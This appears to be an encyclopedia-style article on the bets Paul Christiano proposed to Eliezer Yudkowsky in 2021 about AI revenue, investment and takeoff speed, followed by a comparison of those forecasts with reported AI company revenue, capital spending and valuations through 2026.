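# Paul Christiano's proposed bets on AI revenue and investment before AGI

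## What Christiano offered to bet on, and why

In September 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the dangers of advanced AI, spent several days on Discord looking for something to bet on. Both expected that AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work) would eventually transform the world and might end it. Christiano expected AI to grow into an enormous industry before anything that dangerous existed, while Yudkowsky thought the world economy could look much as usual until very shortly before the world ended. Christiano offered bets on a long list of quantities, many of them sums of money, but in the published logs they never agreed on a bet about AI revenue or investment.

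Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. MIRI later announced his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as an attempt to raise the alarm about superintelligent AI. Christiano led work at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, before founding the Alignment Research Center in 2021.

The discussion began on 14 September, when Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" and Christiano joined that night to argue back. They continued on 20 and 21 September with Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Late on the 21st, Carl Shulman, a researcher close to Christiano's view, took over Christiano's side, and he and Yudkowsky went through the economy sector by sector. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky resumed on 22 September,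 and Christiano and Yudkowsky finished alone on the 24th. MIRI published logs of these discussions in November and December 2021 as part of a series, the "Late 2021 MIRI Conversations", which ended with *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022).

### Slow and fast takeoff

"Takeoff" is the passage from AI with a modest effect on the world to AI with overwhelming power. Christiano's essay defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. World output was growing at 3 to 4% a year when the two men talked, a rate that doubles it in roughly twenty years, so even a slow takeoff would be an unprecedented boom. A slow takeoff also implies that AI changes the world more before AGI than it would in a fast takeoff.

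In a fast takeoff, no such boom comes first. Christiano had described this as growth going from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky said this misdescribed his view. He expected growth to stay at about 5% until everybody died, so nobody would ever measure a year of 3,000% growth.

### From investment to gradual growth

Christiano's case starts from how technologies usually develop. As Cotra summarised it for him on 22 September, new technologies first appear as poor prototypes, like the Wright brothers' aeroplane at Kitty Hawk, and change the world only after a great deal of money and work. On this view AI has already had its equivalent of Kitty Hawk. Cotra's example was AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and what followed corresponds to the decades in which aircraft became useful. Christiano expected smooth progress in quantities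 that many people are paid to improve, such as cost per mile travelled, rather than in ones like height flown, which nobody was competing on in 1903.

Christiano also argued that sudden jumps are less likely in a big industry, because its leading projects have already made the easy improvements and a small group with a clever idea can't get far ahead. Yudkowsky's favourite example of a sudden jump was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a top human Go player in 2016. Christiano conceded that its successor AlphaZero was probably ten years ahead of the earlier trend, but very few people had worked on Go programs before a large laboratory did. He put nuclear weapons at the limit of what seemed plausible to him, and pointed out that the country that built them accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

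This step relies on the historical record, which doesn't fully support it. While looking for disagreements on 24 September, Christiano checked the original paper on the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. The transformer appeared to cut the computation needed for a given quality of translation by about ten times on one language pair and a hundred on another. Christiano said this surprised him and counted against his view. He defended the view by saying that there were many data points and that the jumps were shrinking. Within a few years, he said, a single idea worth a fourfold increase in computing power would be very surprising.

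Rob Bensinger of MIRI raised a different objection. He questioned why a history of ships and bridges should indicate how powerful the first AGI will be, since that depends on facts of computer science. Shulman replied that the history is evidence about how often a single technological idea brings a large jump. He argued that AI could accelerate steeply just by helping to improve its own hardware and software, and that a huge leap at exactly that moment, with no weaker systems before it, would be a "separate, additional miracle".

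A slightly worse AI will probably come before an incredibly intelligent one, and it would already be extremely valuable. Christiano made the same point about "foom", the speakers' word for AI improving itself at runaway speed. If some system could do this in a day, a system that could do it in a month would have existed years earlier and started first. So weaker versions of the dangerous system should already be doing valuable work, including AI research. Their earnings, and the hope of larger ones, attract investment, which makes the field even more crowded. In 2021 he put research and development spending at about $10 billion a year for AI and $100 billion for computing hardware. He expected spending to reach trillions before AGI, mostly in hope of future profit, with revenue "probably" in the trillions as well.

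In a comment under the "Takeoff Speeds" log, Christiano said it would be "crazy" on this picture for someone to spend $1 billion and then generate $100 billion a year in revenue. He found the ratio hard to believe, not the $100 billion itself. Someone seeking profit should have built a worse version of such a valuable product earlier, and that version would itself have been worth billions. $1 billion could be enough only if a whole industry had overlooked a hundredfold annual return. He was surprised by multiples that large, though not by research worth ten times its cost, at least in a case picked because it had worked. He tied this to AGI, telling Yudkowsky that if the world could end out of nowhere, then products earning $100 billion a year should be turning up out of nowhere too. Only this link made revenue worth betting on, and Yudkowsky rejected it because he thought regulation could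 hold back the products without holding back AGI.

### The offers and the estimates

Christiano made the offers partly out of irritation. Yudkowsky had said that people who reasoned like Christiano kept being taken by surprise, and Christiano wanted him to name such a case in advance. On 21 September he said he would bet on any topic Yudkowsky chose, and would make his own forecasts by extending past trends. He also listed some topics. The table separates what he offered to bet on from what he only estimated.

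| Quantity | Figure he gave | Date or trigger | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic value of language models or coding models | None | 2, 5 and 10 years | Offer |
| Someone else's opinion of how machine learning is going | None | 5 years | Offer |
| Industry sizes, wages, model size, computing power per dollar, benchmarks, robotics | None | None | Offer |
| Growth of world output | 10% in one year | Before AGI ends the world | Offer, terms never settled |
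| Value of AI companies | Tens of trillions of dollars | Before AGI ends the world | Put to Yudkowsky as a question, with an offer to bet on the market |
| Income from Codex, OpenAI's coding model | Under $10 million a year at first, then doubling yearly | No starting date | Estimate, discussed as a bet |
| Value of machine translation | About $100 million a year, growing nearer 2x than 10x a year | From 2021 | Estimate |
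| Training one model | $100 billion | Before AGI | Estimate |
| The whole effort to build transformative AI | About $10 trillion in total | Up to transformative AI | Estimate |
| Computing hardware and software, with their R&D | 10 to 20% of GDP | When AI takes over its own improvement | Estimate |

Christiano named no sums in the offers that had dates. Nearly all the sums he named elsewhere were undated, and he tied the large ones to events that might be five or forty years away. He gave a pace only for Codex and translation.

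Christiano was fairly exact about translation, expecting most of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, to come in years when the value less than tripled. Growing from $100 million to $10 billion, for instance, would take between six and seven years if the value doubled each year, but only two if it grew tenfold each year. His $100 million figure was for machine translation alone; Shulman put the whole translation industry at tens of billions. In the same comments, Christiano proposed a more general bet that almost all AI profits would come from areas that had been nearly as profitable in the years just before, though he gave no threshold for "nearly".

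Christiano's $100 billion figure was for training a single model. He and his colleagues were writing behind spoiler tags at this point to avoid influencing one another, and he supposed that Google would invest that much in one model while the industry as a whole spent far more. He called the figure only slightly on the high side, though he thought several firms might share the cost. It was more than eight thousand times the cost of training GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, which Yudkowsky put at $12 million.

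The $10 trillion covered all the factories, data centres, hardware, software and research needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Christiano named the sum only after reading Yudkowsky's guess that he was about to say something like $10 trillion, but he said he often had that range in mind. A day later Yudkowsky spoke of $10 trillion "to train a model", a hundred times Christiano's figure for one model.

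The share of GDP was Christiano's boldest number. World output in 2021 was a little under $100 trillion, so 10 to 20% of it would be roughly $10 trillion to $20 trillion a year. That fits poorly with a total of $10 trillion for the whole project, although the sector would include a lot of computing unrelated to building AGI, and Christiano said the $10 trillion might be several times too low because top researchers' pay adjusts slowly. These were order-of-magnitude estimates typed quickly in a chat, so they shouldn't be read more precisely than that.

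Shulman added figures for how much room AI had to grow. He put American manufacturing in the trillions, finance at over a trillion, restaurants, groceries and hotels at around a trillion together, and software at close to half a trillion. He argued that regulation left much of this open to automation. These figures are the sizes of existing sectors, so they are limits on what AI might earn there, not forecasts.

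### World output and Nvidia shares

Late on 14 September Christiano proposed a bet on world output growing by 10% in a single year before doom. He thought this very likely, though perhaps too late to be useful. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from the pandemic, and said that if AI plainly caused such growth he would feel fairly good about conceding that Christiano's story had begun. They never wrote the terms down. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could not win until the world ended. Christiano wanted a way to give him credit earlier, and a week later still disliked the bet for the same reason.

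The exchange on shares looked more like an ordinary bet. Christiano believed that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sold them for ten times what they cost, and that competitors would reduce this margin. Yudkowsky said that such a large lead didn't fit the world Christiano described very well. Christiano predicted that Nvidia would fall relative to other companies exposed to AI, even if the general boom raised Nvidia's price, and suggested comparing it with TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures advanced chips. He had lost on a similar trade the year before, when his semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia rose 70%, but he liked the trade better for the coming year. Yudkowsky thought that comparing two shares was too noisy a test, mentioned the risk of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and asked how long the margin was supposed to take to shrink. He had no opposing forecast, so Christiano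 was betting against the market rather than against him.

The outcome of that bet would have shown something about competition in chips but very little about takeoff. Shulman also thought rivals might displace Nvidia, but he still expected the use of AI chips to keep growing enormously. Christiano had put much of his modest wealth into AI companies, and he asked whether their continued rise shouldn't surprise Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky answered that he believed Soares, who broadly shared his view, had invested in them too.

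### What would have counted against him

Yudkowsky said which levels of spending would move him towards Christiano's view, and asked what would move Christiano towards his. Christiano's most general answer was low overall growth in AI. He was forecasting that AI would rise "to absurd levels quite fast", while Yudkowsky's view allowed for AI staying small. A small industry would therefore be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view, even though Yudkowsky had not predicted one.

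His other signs were mostly gaps between what AI could do and the money it earned or attracted. He would be troubled by AI that looked very smart but added little value, or by Google running giant projects to automate its own work with no large effect outside the company. When Christiano and colleagues returned to the question on 22 September, he added AI that could fully replace human programmers while total investment in improving it remained small, and a DeepMind demonstration worth perhaps ten times the laboratory's research costs. Two days later he agreed that it would be significant evidence against his view if DeepMind matched Google Brain's translation quality the following year with a tenth of the computing power.

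Christiano admitted that most of these would be hard to turn into bets, and he set no threshold for low AI growth. He came closest in a comment under the log of 20 and 21 September. He wrote that if takeoff turned out to be fast, the most likely way was that investment in AI research never rose above 1%, leaving AI companies at only 1% of the economy when takeoff happened.

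## Why Yudkowsky thought the bets would not separate their views

Yudkowsky had no rival forecast for most of the quantities on Christiano's list. He expected business as usual until the end, so he would forecast an industry's size as Christiano would, by extrapolating past trends. If Christiano predicted three more years of Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, Yudkowsky would predict the same. He said he didn't know much about the period before the end, but he had reasons to think AI revenue and investment could look ordinary even when AGI was close.

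### How AGI could be close and still earn little

Yudkowsky relied most on a comparison with chimpanzees. He thought they have at least 95% of the machinery of a human brain but less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. An AI with nearly all the ideas needed for AGI might likewise be worth little until someone supplied the last one. Christiano's essay answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, while AI companies work on usefulness directly. Yudkowsky replied that humans are still proof that a small change in design can bring a huge range of abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. Christiano doubted that too, because he thought the difference between the two species was mostly brain size. One case can't show how often such jumps happen, though it is the closest precedent either man had.

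Yudkowsky also expected research prototypes to be far ahead of anything on sale. He imagined a company that could have used its world-ending technology to build a true self-driving car, but regulators would not have approved the car until a few years after everyone had died. He did not think the dangerous prototype had to come from the best-funded part of the field, either. He wrote that there might be a trillion dollars of what looked like AI research while somebody built the fatal system outside it, much as the Wright brothers worked outside the main spending on transport. This is his strongest argument against the revenue bets, because it would apply even if Christiano won them.

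Yudkowsky thought regulation and slow adoption would hold products back further. In the log of 21 September, he called a car that can handle 99% of road situations almost worthless economically, although he said a society that allowed new cities could build one around such cars and profit enormously. Cotra answered that large gains could come from industries that regulators mostly leave alone, such as chip design, manufacturing and logistics. Google was already using machine learning to allocate work among its own AI chips. Christiano added that nobody on either side expected explosive growth to start with housing or healthcare, so obstacles there mattered little. Yudkowsky partly conceded, saying that a rise of only 10% in world output would feel much more like part of a runaway process if it happened because the production of computing power had quadrupled.

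Regulation is a fairly weak objection to revenue bets. It applies mainly to world output, which Yudkowsky described as the sum of so many small things that no single improvement moves it much. Software faces few regulatory barriers, and he said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a relatively unregulated product, such as Codex or romantic chatbots. He could imagine those chatbots being a hundred-billion-dollar industry ten years later, with no AGI yet. He would be only mildly surprised if AI were "a pretty big deal" by then.

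Yudkowsky's last reason was that investors might not smooth AI's growth, as Christiano expected, by seeing its value early and investing. He pointed out that shares in Evergrande, a troubled Chinese property company, and in others close to it were falling sharply that week, although he had been reading about its problems for several weeks. He asked why the economic impact of AI should be any smoother if heavily traded markets react late and suddenly. Christiano replied that the wider market had fallen 1.5% from Friday to Tuesday, after a drift of 2.5% over the previous two weeks, and left readers to draw their own conclusions. Yudkowsky agreed that 2% was close to noise and said he had meant the larger swings in shares close to Evergrande. A few weeks' delay in a share price is also weak evidence about whether an industry will overlook a hundredfold return for years.

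### Likelihood ratios

A bet can separate two views only to the extent that its outcome has different probabilities under each. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the probability of the actual outcome under one view by its probability under the other. Suppose Christiano had given 60% to some revenue figure and Yudkowsky 55%. If the figure came true, the ratio would be 60/55, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour. An observer multiplies their starting odds by this ratio, so someone who had thought the two views equally likely would raise their confidence in Christiano's view only from 50% to about 52%.

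Christiano worked through a stronger case in the comments under the first log, when the two men were comparing forecasts for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He supposed they had eight such bets, each on an event to which he gave a 4% chance and Yudkowsky 12%. Each event that fails to happen favours Christiano by a factor of 0.96/0.88, or about 1.09. If the events are independent, these factors multiply, so eight failures favour him by (0.96/0.88)^8, or about 2. If one of the eight happens, it favours Yudkowsky by a factor of 0.12/0.04, or 3, but the seven failures reduce this to about 1.6 (Christiano said about 1.5).

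| Events that happen, out of eight | Probability if Christiano is right | Probability if Yudkowsky is right | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72% | 36% | 2.0 for Christiano |
| One | 24% | 39% | 1.6 for Yudkowsky |
| Two | 4% | 19% | 5.3 for Yudkowsky |

Eight bets on questions where one man's probability was three times the other's would most likely leave a neutral observer about two-thirds confident in one of the two men. Even if Yudkowsky's probabilities were correct, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that none of the eight events would happen. These figures also assume that the events are independent, which overstates how much the bets would reveal, since one new technique could easily bring about several of the events together. Revenue bets would have been even weaker evidence if, as Yudkowsky expected, both men had extended the same curve.

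### The sums he conceded

Yudkowsky did expect the two views to differ over some large enough amounts of money. When Christiano first mentioned trillions in research spending and revenue, on 14 September, Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. A week later, before reading Christiano's figures, he said more cautiously that he would start to be surprised, though not greatly, if more money went into AGI than into one TSMC chip factory.

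Yudkowsky thought that once spending on "particular AGI megaprojects" passed $50 billion, an outside observer should start to think, weakly, that the world looked more like Christiano's. At $10 trillion, he thought the evidence would favour Christiano by perhaps 20 to 1, unless he was overestimating how firmly Christiano predicted such spending. Since Christiano could give it at most a 100% chance, that ratio means Yudkowsky gave it at most 5%. An observer who had favoured Yudkowsky's view ten to one would end up favouring Christiano's two to one.

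On 22 September, in a conversation whose three main speakers were again Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he restated the first level as $50 billion "invested in a model". He didn't remark on the change, and may not have noticed it in a fast-moving chat. It matters a good deal to anyone checking the forecast later, because a megaproject can include data centres, chips, staff and many models, so its cost could pass $50 billion long before anyone spent that much on a single model. The description of the $10 trillion figure changed in the same way.

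Yudkowsky also hedged more on the $50 billion the second time. He said a corporation could simply decide to spend that much, and he could imagine reading the headline years before the end. He told a story in which a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis so impressed Jeff Bezos that he put $50 billion into a successor model, which then destroyed the world. In that story, the investment arrives on schedule and takeoff is still fast. Yudkowsky never gave a likelihood ratio for the $50 billion, but this example suggests that it should be small.

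The third sign was pay. Cotra had asked the day before whether good hardware and software researchers would ever earn $20 million a year. Yudkowsky said that if this became an ordinary salary for "ordinary fairly-good programmers", it would fit Christiano's forecast much better than his own. Enormous offers to a few famous researchers don't count under this wording.

Yudkowsky complained that Christiano could win but not lose on the $10 trillion and the salaries, because Christiano hadn't said when they would happen. If neither man expected $10 trillion of spending by 2026, its absence that year would be about equally likely on both views and so would barely favor either. But if spending reached $10 trillion in any year, that would strongly favor Christiano's view. The complaint is fair for these thresholds, but Christiano could easily have fixed the problem by attaching amounts to the two-,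 five- and ten-year dates he had already offered. Neither man did so in the logs.

### Bets that pay out after the end of the world

Christiano himself complained that Yudkowsky could win the bet on world output only when the world ended. By then, Yudkowsky said, bets "can no longer settle". He saw some small value in people declaring him right six months before the end. Christiano said he cared a lot about those six months, but expected everything to be clearer by then with or without a bet.

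Betting money made this problem worse. Christiano said that in a bet for dollars he would weigh each possible world by how much a dollar was worth in it. A dollar is worth nothing after human extinction, and it might be worth less during an AI boom to someone whose AI shares had already risen. The odds he would accept would therefore reflect his finances as well as his beliefs. He could have avoided part of this problem by paying Yudkowsky at the start and collecting later if the boom came first. But Yudkowsky mostly wanted credit early enough to persuade people, "while there's still a year or two left on the timeline".

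The two also misunderstood each other about options, contracts that pay out if a price moves far enough. Yudkowsky thought that someone who expected a smooth world should sell him cheap insurance against sharp moves, including stock market falls. Christiano replied that such options cost much more than the frequency of crashes would justify. The usual explanation is that people especially want money when markets fall, so a seller can charge extra whether or not he expects a smooth world. Christiano said he would probably sell options on sharp rises at better than market odds. This confused Yudkowsky, who thought someone forecasting an economic boom should want to own those options. Christiano said he already had exposure to a boom through shares, and that options were a terrible way to track it.

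They could avoid most of this by staking reputation, as they later did when they staked "epistemic credit" on an Olympiad forecast. The problem hardly arises for revenue, because a bet on what AI companies earn in a given year settles the next year, provided the world still exists.

### Track records and Cotra's basket

Christiano also answered the charge that events kept surprising people who reasoned like him. He argued that if both methods gave the same answer to every question before the end, neither could have the better track record. The two men might still disagree about AGI, but then Yudkowsky would have to win that argument on its merits. This seems right, and Yudkowsky partly accepted it. He said he was trying to replace the accusation with a milder one, that when he tried to use Christiano's style of reasoning himself, it accounted poorly for the past.

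Yudkowsky's underlying worry was that after any surprise, somebody can find a curve that fits it and claim that everything went as expected. His example was Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 projected the growth of computing power. Yudkowsky thought Moravec had projected the curve correctly but drawn only wrong conclusions from it. Christiano and Cotra disputed this, because they read Moravec as expecting human-level AI decades later than Yudkowsky remembered. The example still shows how someone could forecast AI revenue correctly and learn little about when AGI will arrive. But Yudkowsky's own record of predicting surprises in advance was no better. Before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, superforecasters, people with unusually good results in forecasting contests, had given it a 20% chance of winning, and he hadn't disagreed.

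Yudkowsky said that in 2015 he couldn't have predicted that Go in particular would break its trend. He could only have bet on a collection of trends, expecting some of them to break. Cotra therefore proposed taking a basket of N performance measures and betting on whether more than K of them would rise faster than expected from model size within two or three years. Christiano was willing to bet on any measure of how often trends broke upward.

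Yudkowsky doubted that he and Christiano could agree on what a "break" was or what probabilities to start from. He expected AI to pass ever more quickly from matching people at a task to far surpassing them, and he imagined Christiano plotting that acceleration and calling it a trend. He also expected benchmark scores to stay on course because researchers aim at them, even when the scores stop reflecting real ability. He would have preferred forecasts made from two early data points, without seeing the graphs. These difficulties do make the terms of a bet hard to write, but Yudkowsky called himself perhaps "overly gloomy", and he probably was about this. Cotra had already dealt with the main difficulty by tying the bet to model size instead of the calendar, and a numerical threshold for a break, fixed in advance, would have dealt with much of the rest.

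### Revenue in particular

They came closest to a revenue bet of this kind with Codex. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano might win if its revenue grew as a smooth exponential, that he himself might win if it looked "jumpier", and that neither would gain if it stagnated. He asked how they would quantify that, and they moved on. He also raised the problem that revenue, unlike benchmarks, might barely reflect a large jump in ability. If several companies sell similar coding tools, competition can hold down their earnings even as the tools become far more valuable to users.

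Christiano's position made a quick test harder. On 24 September he said that none of the deep-learning laboratories was close to paying for itself and that hope of future profit was driving investment. Yudkowsky replied that it was a shame Christiano's view couldn't be falsified yet, since Yudkowsky thought the world might end before most laboratories broke even. He suggested asking Open Philanthropy to measure the laboratories' earnings. Christiano preferred to talk about progress on particular machine-learning tasks. He thought it would be very hard to judge whether money had reached all the important niches in a way that was informative about takeoff.

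In their exchanges that autumn, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky said the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI.

A revenue bet could be worth making without falsifying anything. A comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* suggested betting on softer quantities, such as whether anyone would carry out a $1 billion training run, because worldviews are usually "modestly undermined" rather than falsified. A bet of this kind with a deadline would have avoided the settlement problem and most of the trouble with regulation. But it would still have required Yudkowsky to give a probability that differed from Christiano's, and he kept saying that he had none to give on questions about money.

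## AI revenue and investment since 2021, against the 2021 figures

When Christiano offered his bets, OpenAI had very little revenue, and Anthropic, founded that year, had nothing to sell. In the third quarter of 2026, their combined revenue was about $27 billion. But of the large sums Christiano and Yudkowsky named, spending has clearly passed only the smallest, $50 billion for a megaproject.

### Revenue

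Earned revenue is what a company takes in over a stated period. Annualised revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is well above earned revenue. Anthropic ended 2025 with annualised revenue of about $9 billion, but its earned revenue for the year was $4.6 billion. OpenAI won't explain how it calculates its annualised figure, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

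| Period | OpenAI, earned | OpenAI, annualised at the end | Anthropic, earned | Anthropic, annualised at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | $6 billion | about $0.4 billion | $1 billion |
| 2025 | about $13 billion | over $20 billion | $4.6 billion | $9 billion |
| January to September 2026 | about $17 billion (April to September only) | about $50 billion | $33.2 billion | about $80 billion (October) |

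The figures for Anthropic's earned revenue come from documents it filed before going public in November 2026. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, cites Reuters' report on a draft filing, which showed revenue growing twelvefold in 2025. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, quotes quarterly revenue for 2026 of $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion from the later filing. The $80 billion figure is Sacra's own estimate.

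OpenAI is still private, so its numbers come from its own announcements and from reporters with access to investors. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That growth implies second-quarter revenue of a little under $7 billion, so the table gives about $17 billion for the two quarters and leaves out the first quarter.

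Accounting differences explain part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Anthropic seems to count the full price of some sales made through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while OpenAI counts certain cloud sales only after subtracting the cloud company's share, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through those companies' marketplaces, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. If the marketplaces kept a fifth of each sale, OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's total by about a tenth, and Anthropic would still be well ahead.

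### Investment

The four largest spenders, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, together had roughly $130 billion in capital expenditure in 2021 and $150 billion in each of the next two years. The total rose to about $230 billion in 2024 and $400 billion in 2025. As of February 2026, they planned to spend around $650 billion that year. These sums include Amazon's warehouses and much else unrelated to AI, though AI accounts for most of the growth since 2023.

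Individual data centres have become very expensive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August 2025 that one drawing a gigawatt of power costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including its chips. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana are both designed to draw at least that much power.

Anthropic mostly rents its computing power, and its contracts are larger still. The draft that Reuters saw listed at least $518 billion of spending commitments over a decade, including $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. By November the total was $895.4 billion, with about half due before 2031 and $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's actual computing and infrastructure costs over the first nine months of 2026 were $18.8 billion.

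Training a single model costs far less than any of this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated about $490 million for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Newer models have probably cost more, but company accounts give upper limits. Anthropic's $18.8 billion covered every model it trained in those months and all the computing it used to serve customers. OpenAI's total costs, excluding pay in shares, were about $38 billion over the second and third quarters. Google and Meta don't publish figures that would settle the question for their own models, but $50 billion would have been more than half of Alphabet's capital expenditure in 2025.

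### The 2021 statements and where they stand

| Statement from 2021 | Latest figure | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 billion on an AGI megaproject | Gigawatt sites at $50 billion or more each; OpenAI's costs of about $38 billion in six months | Passed |
| $50 billion on one model | About $0.5 billion for Grok 4; $18.8 billion for all Anthropic's computing in nine months | Not passed |
| $100 billion on one model | As above | Not passed |
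| $10 trillion in all for transformative AI | Probably under $2 trillion of capital expenditure by the four largest spenders since 2021, for all purposes | Not passed |
| AI companies worth tens of trillions | About $3.4 trillion for OpenAI and Anthropic; over $20 trillion with chip makers and cloud companies | Cannot be judged |
| Computing at 10 to 20% of GDP | About 5%, on a broad definition | Not passed |
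| $20 million a year for ordinary good programmers | Median pay of about $130,000 for American software developers | Not passed |
| World output doubling in four years | About 14% growth over the four years to 2025 | Not passed |

Whether there has been a $50 billion megaproject depends a little on what counts as one. It may be that no single site has yet had $50 billion in cash spent on it. But if a laboratory's whole effort to build AGI counts, OpenAI's passed $50 billion during 2026 at the latest, since its costs in 2025 and early 2026 come on top of the $38 billion.

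The valuation can't be judged because Christiano never said which companies he meant. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives Anthropic's value at its share offering as about $1.5 trillion, and the shares have since risen 45%, making it worth roughly $2.2 trillion. OpenAI was seeking money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has since lowered its target. If "AI companies" also means Nvidia, TSMC, the chip designer Broadcom and the four big spenders, those seven were already worth close to $20 trillion at the end of 2025. But most of the four big spenders' profits still come from advertising, shopping and ordinary software, so that total is a poor measure of what investors think AI is worth.

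Gartner, a market-research firm, forecast about $6 trillion of spending on information technology in 2026, or about 5% of world GDP (about $120 trillion). That share is too high by Christiano's definition, because it includes phone and internet services, which he left out. He expected 10 to 20% only once AI takes over its own improvement, so a lower share before then doesn't contradict him.

Meta offered pay packages of $100 million or more to a few star researchers in 2025, but Yudkowsky's test was about ordinary programmers, whose pay would have to rise about 150-fold to meet it.

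World output is the furthest from what a slow takeoff requires. The International Monetary Fund put 2025 growth at 3.3% and in January 2026 forecast the same for 2026, similar to the rate in the years before the pandemic. Doubling output in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, and even the bet on a single year of 10% growth would require three times the current rate.

### Was the growth gradual?

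Capital expenditure grew smoothly, and the four companies' total never doubled in a year. Revenue growth has been much less smooth. OpenAI's revenue grew about elevenfold a year from under $30 million in 2022, the year it released ChatGPT, to $3.7 billion in 2024. It then grew 3.5-fold in 2025 and almost threefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 and twelvefold again in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

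Combined revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic grew somewhat more steadily than either company's alone, because Anthropic's growth sped up as OpenAI's slowed. The total rose from about $4 billion in 2024 to nearly $18 billion in 2025, a factor of 4.3. That is still much faster than the annual doubling Christiano had guessed for Codex.

Christiano's Codex estimate looks far too low, although it can't be scored exactly because OpenAI withdrew the original model in 2023 and gave its name to a new coding agent in 2025. Revenue that started at $10 million in 2021 and doubled every year would have reached $320 million by 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's rival coding agent, reached $1 billion of annualised revenue within six months of its public launch and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Yudkowsky had named lightly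 regulated software, and Codex specifically, as the most likely place for a sudden jump in revenue.

Christiano's stronger claim was that nobody would spend $1 billion and then bring in $100 billion a year. Anthropic is the best candidate for a counterexample. Its operating costs came to about $16 billion over 2024 and 2025, and by the third quarter of 2026 its annualized revenue was $68 billion, about four times those costs. Including 2026 costs raises the total to about $50 billion and lowers the ratio to 1.4.

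Counting only investors' money gives a higher ratio of revenue to investment. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It had therefore used about $10 billion of investors' money to reach that $68 billion a year in revenue, a ratio of nearly seven. But this leaves out spending funded by customers' payments, as well as the data centres that Amazon and Google built at their own expense and rented out. OpenAI's early history gives a lower ratio. Microsoft had invested about $3 billion in OpenAI before ChatGPT appeared, and two years later OpenAI was earning $3.7 billion a year.

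All of these ratios are far below a hundred. Worse versions also sold first, as Christiano said they would. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $87 million in January 2024 to $80 billion, passing $1 billion, $9 billion and $30 billion along the way. Revenue rose very steeply, but investors could see it rising and put in more money at each stage.

### Whether the laboratories cover their costs

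In 2021 Christiano said that none of the deep-learning laboratories was close to paying for itself. Anthropic now roughly does. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company blamed the loss mainly on buying computing power at short notice, which costs much more than buying it under long contracts. It also booked about $2 billion for matching its employees' charitable donations. Over nine months its operating loss was $1.3 billion, small beside its revenue of $33 billion, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

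Anthropic's net loss for the same nine months was $104 billion, one of the largest any company has reported. Nearly all of this was an accounting charge that involved no cash payment. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and as the company became more valuable, accounting rules required it to record the increase in the notes' value as a loss.

OpenAI is a long way from covering its costs. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's figures for investors. Including that pay, it lost $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. The loss before share-based pay fell from 150% of revenue in the second quarter to 109% in the third. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, and a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that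 it has $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate.

Covering this year's costs is also easier than covering the spending commitments. Williams (2026) argued in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic's yearly revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what the company has promised to spend.

### Nvidia and TSMC

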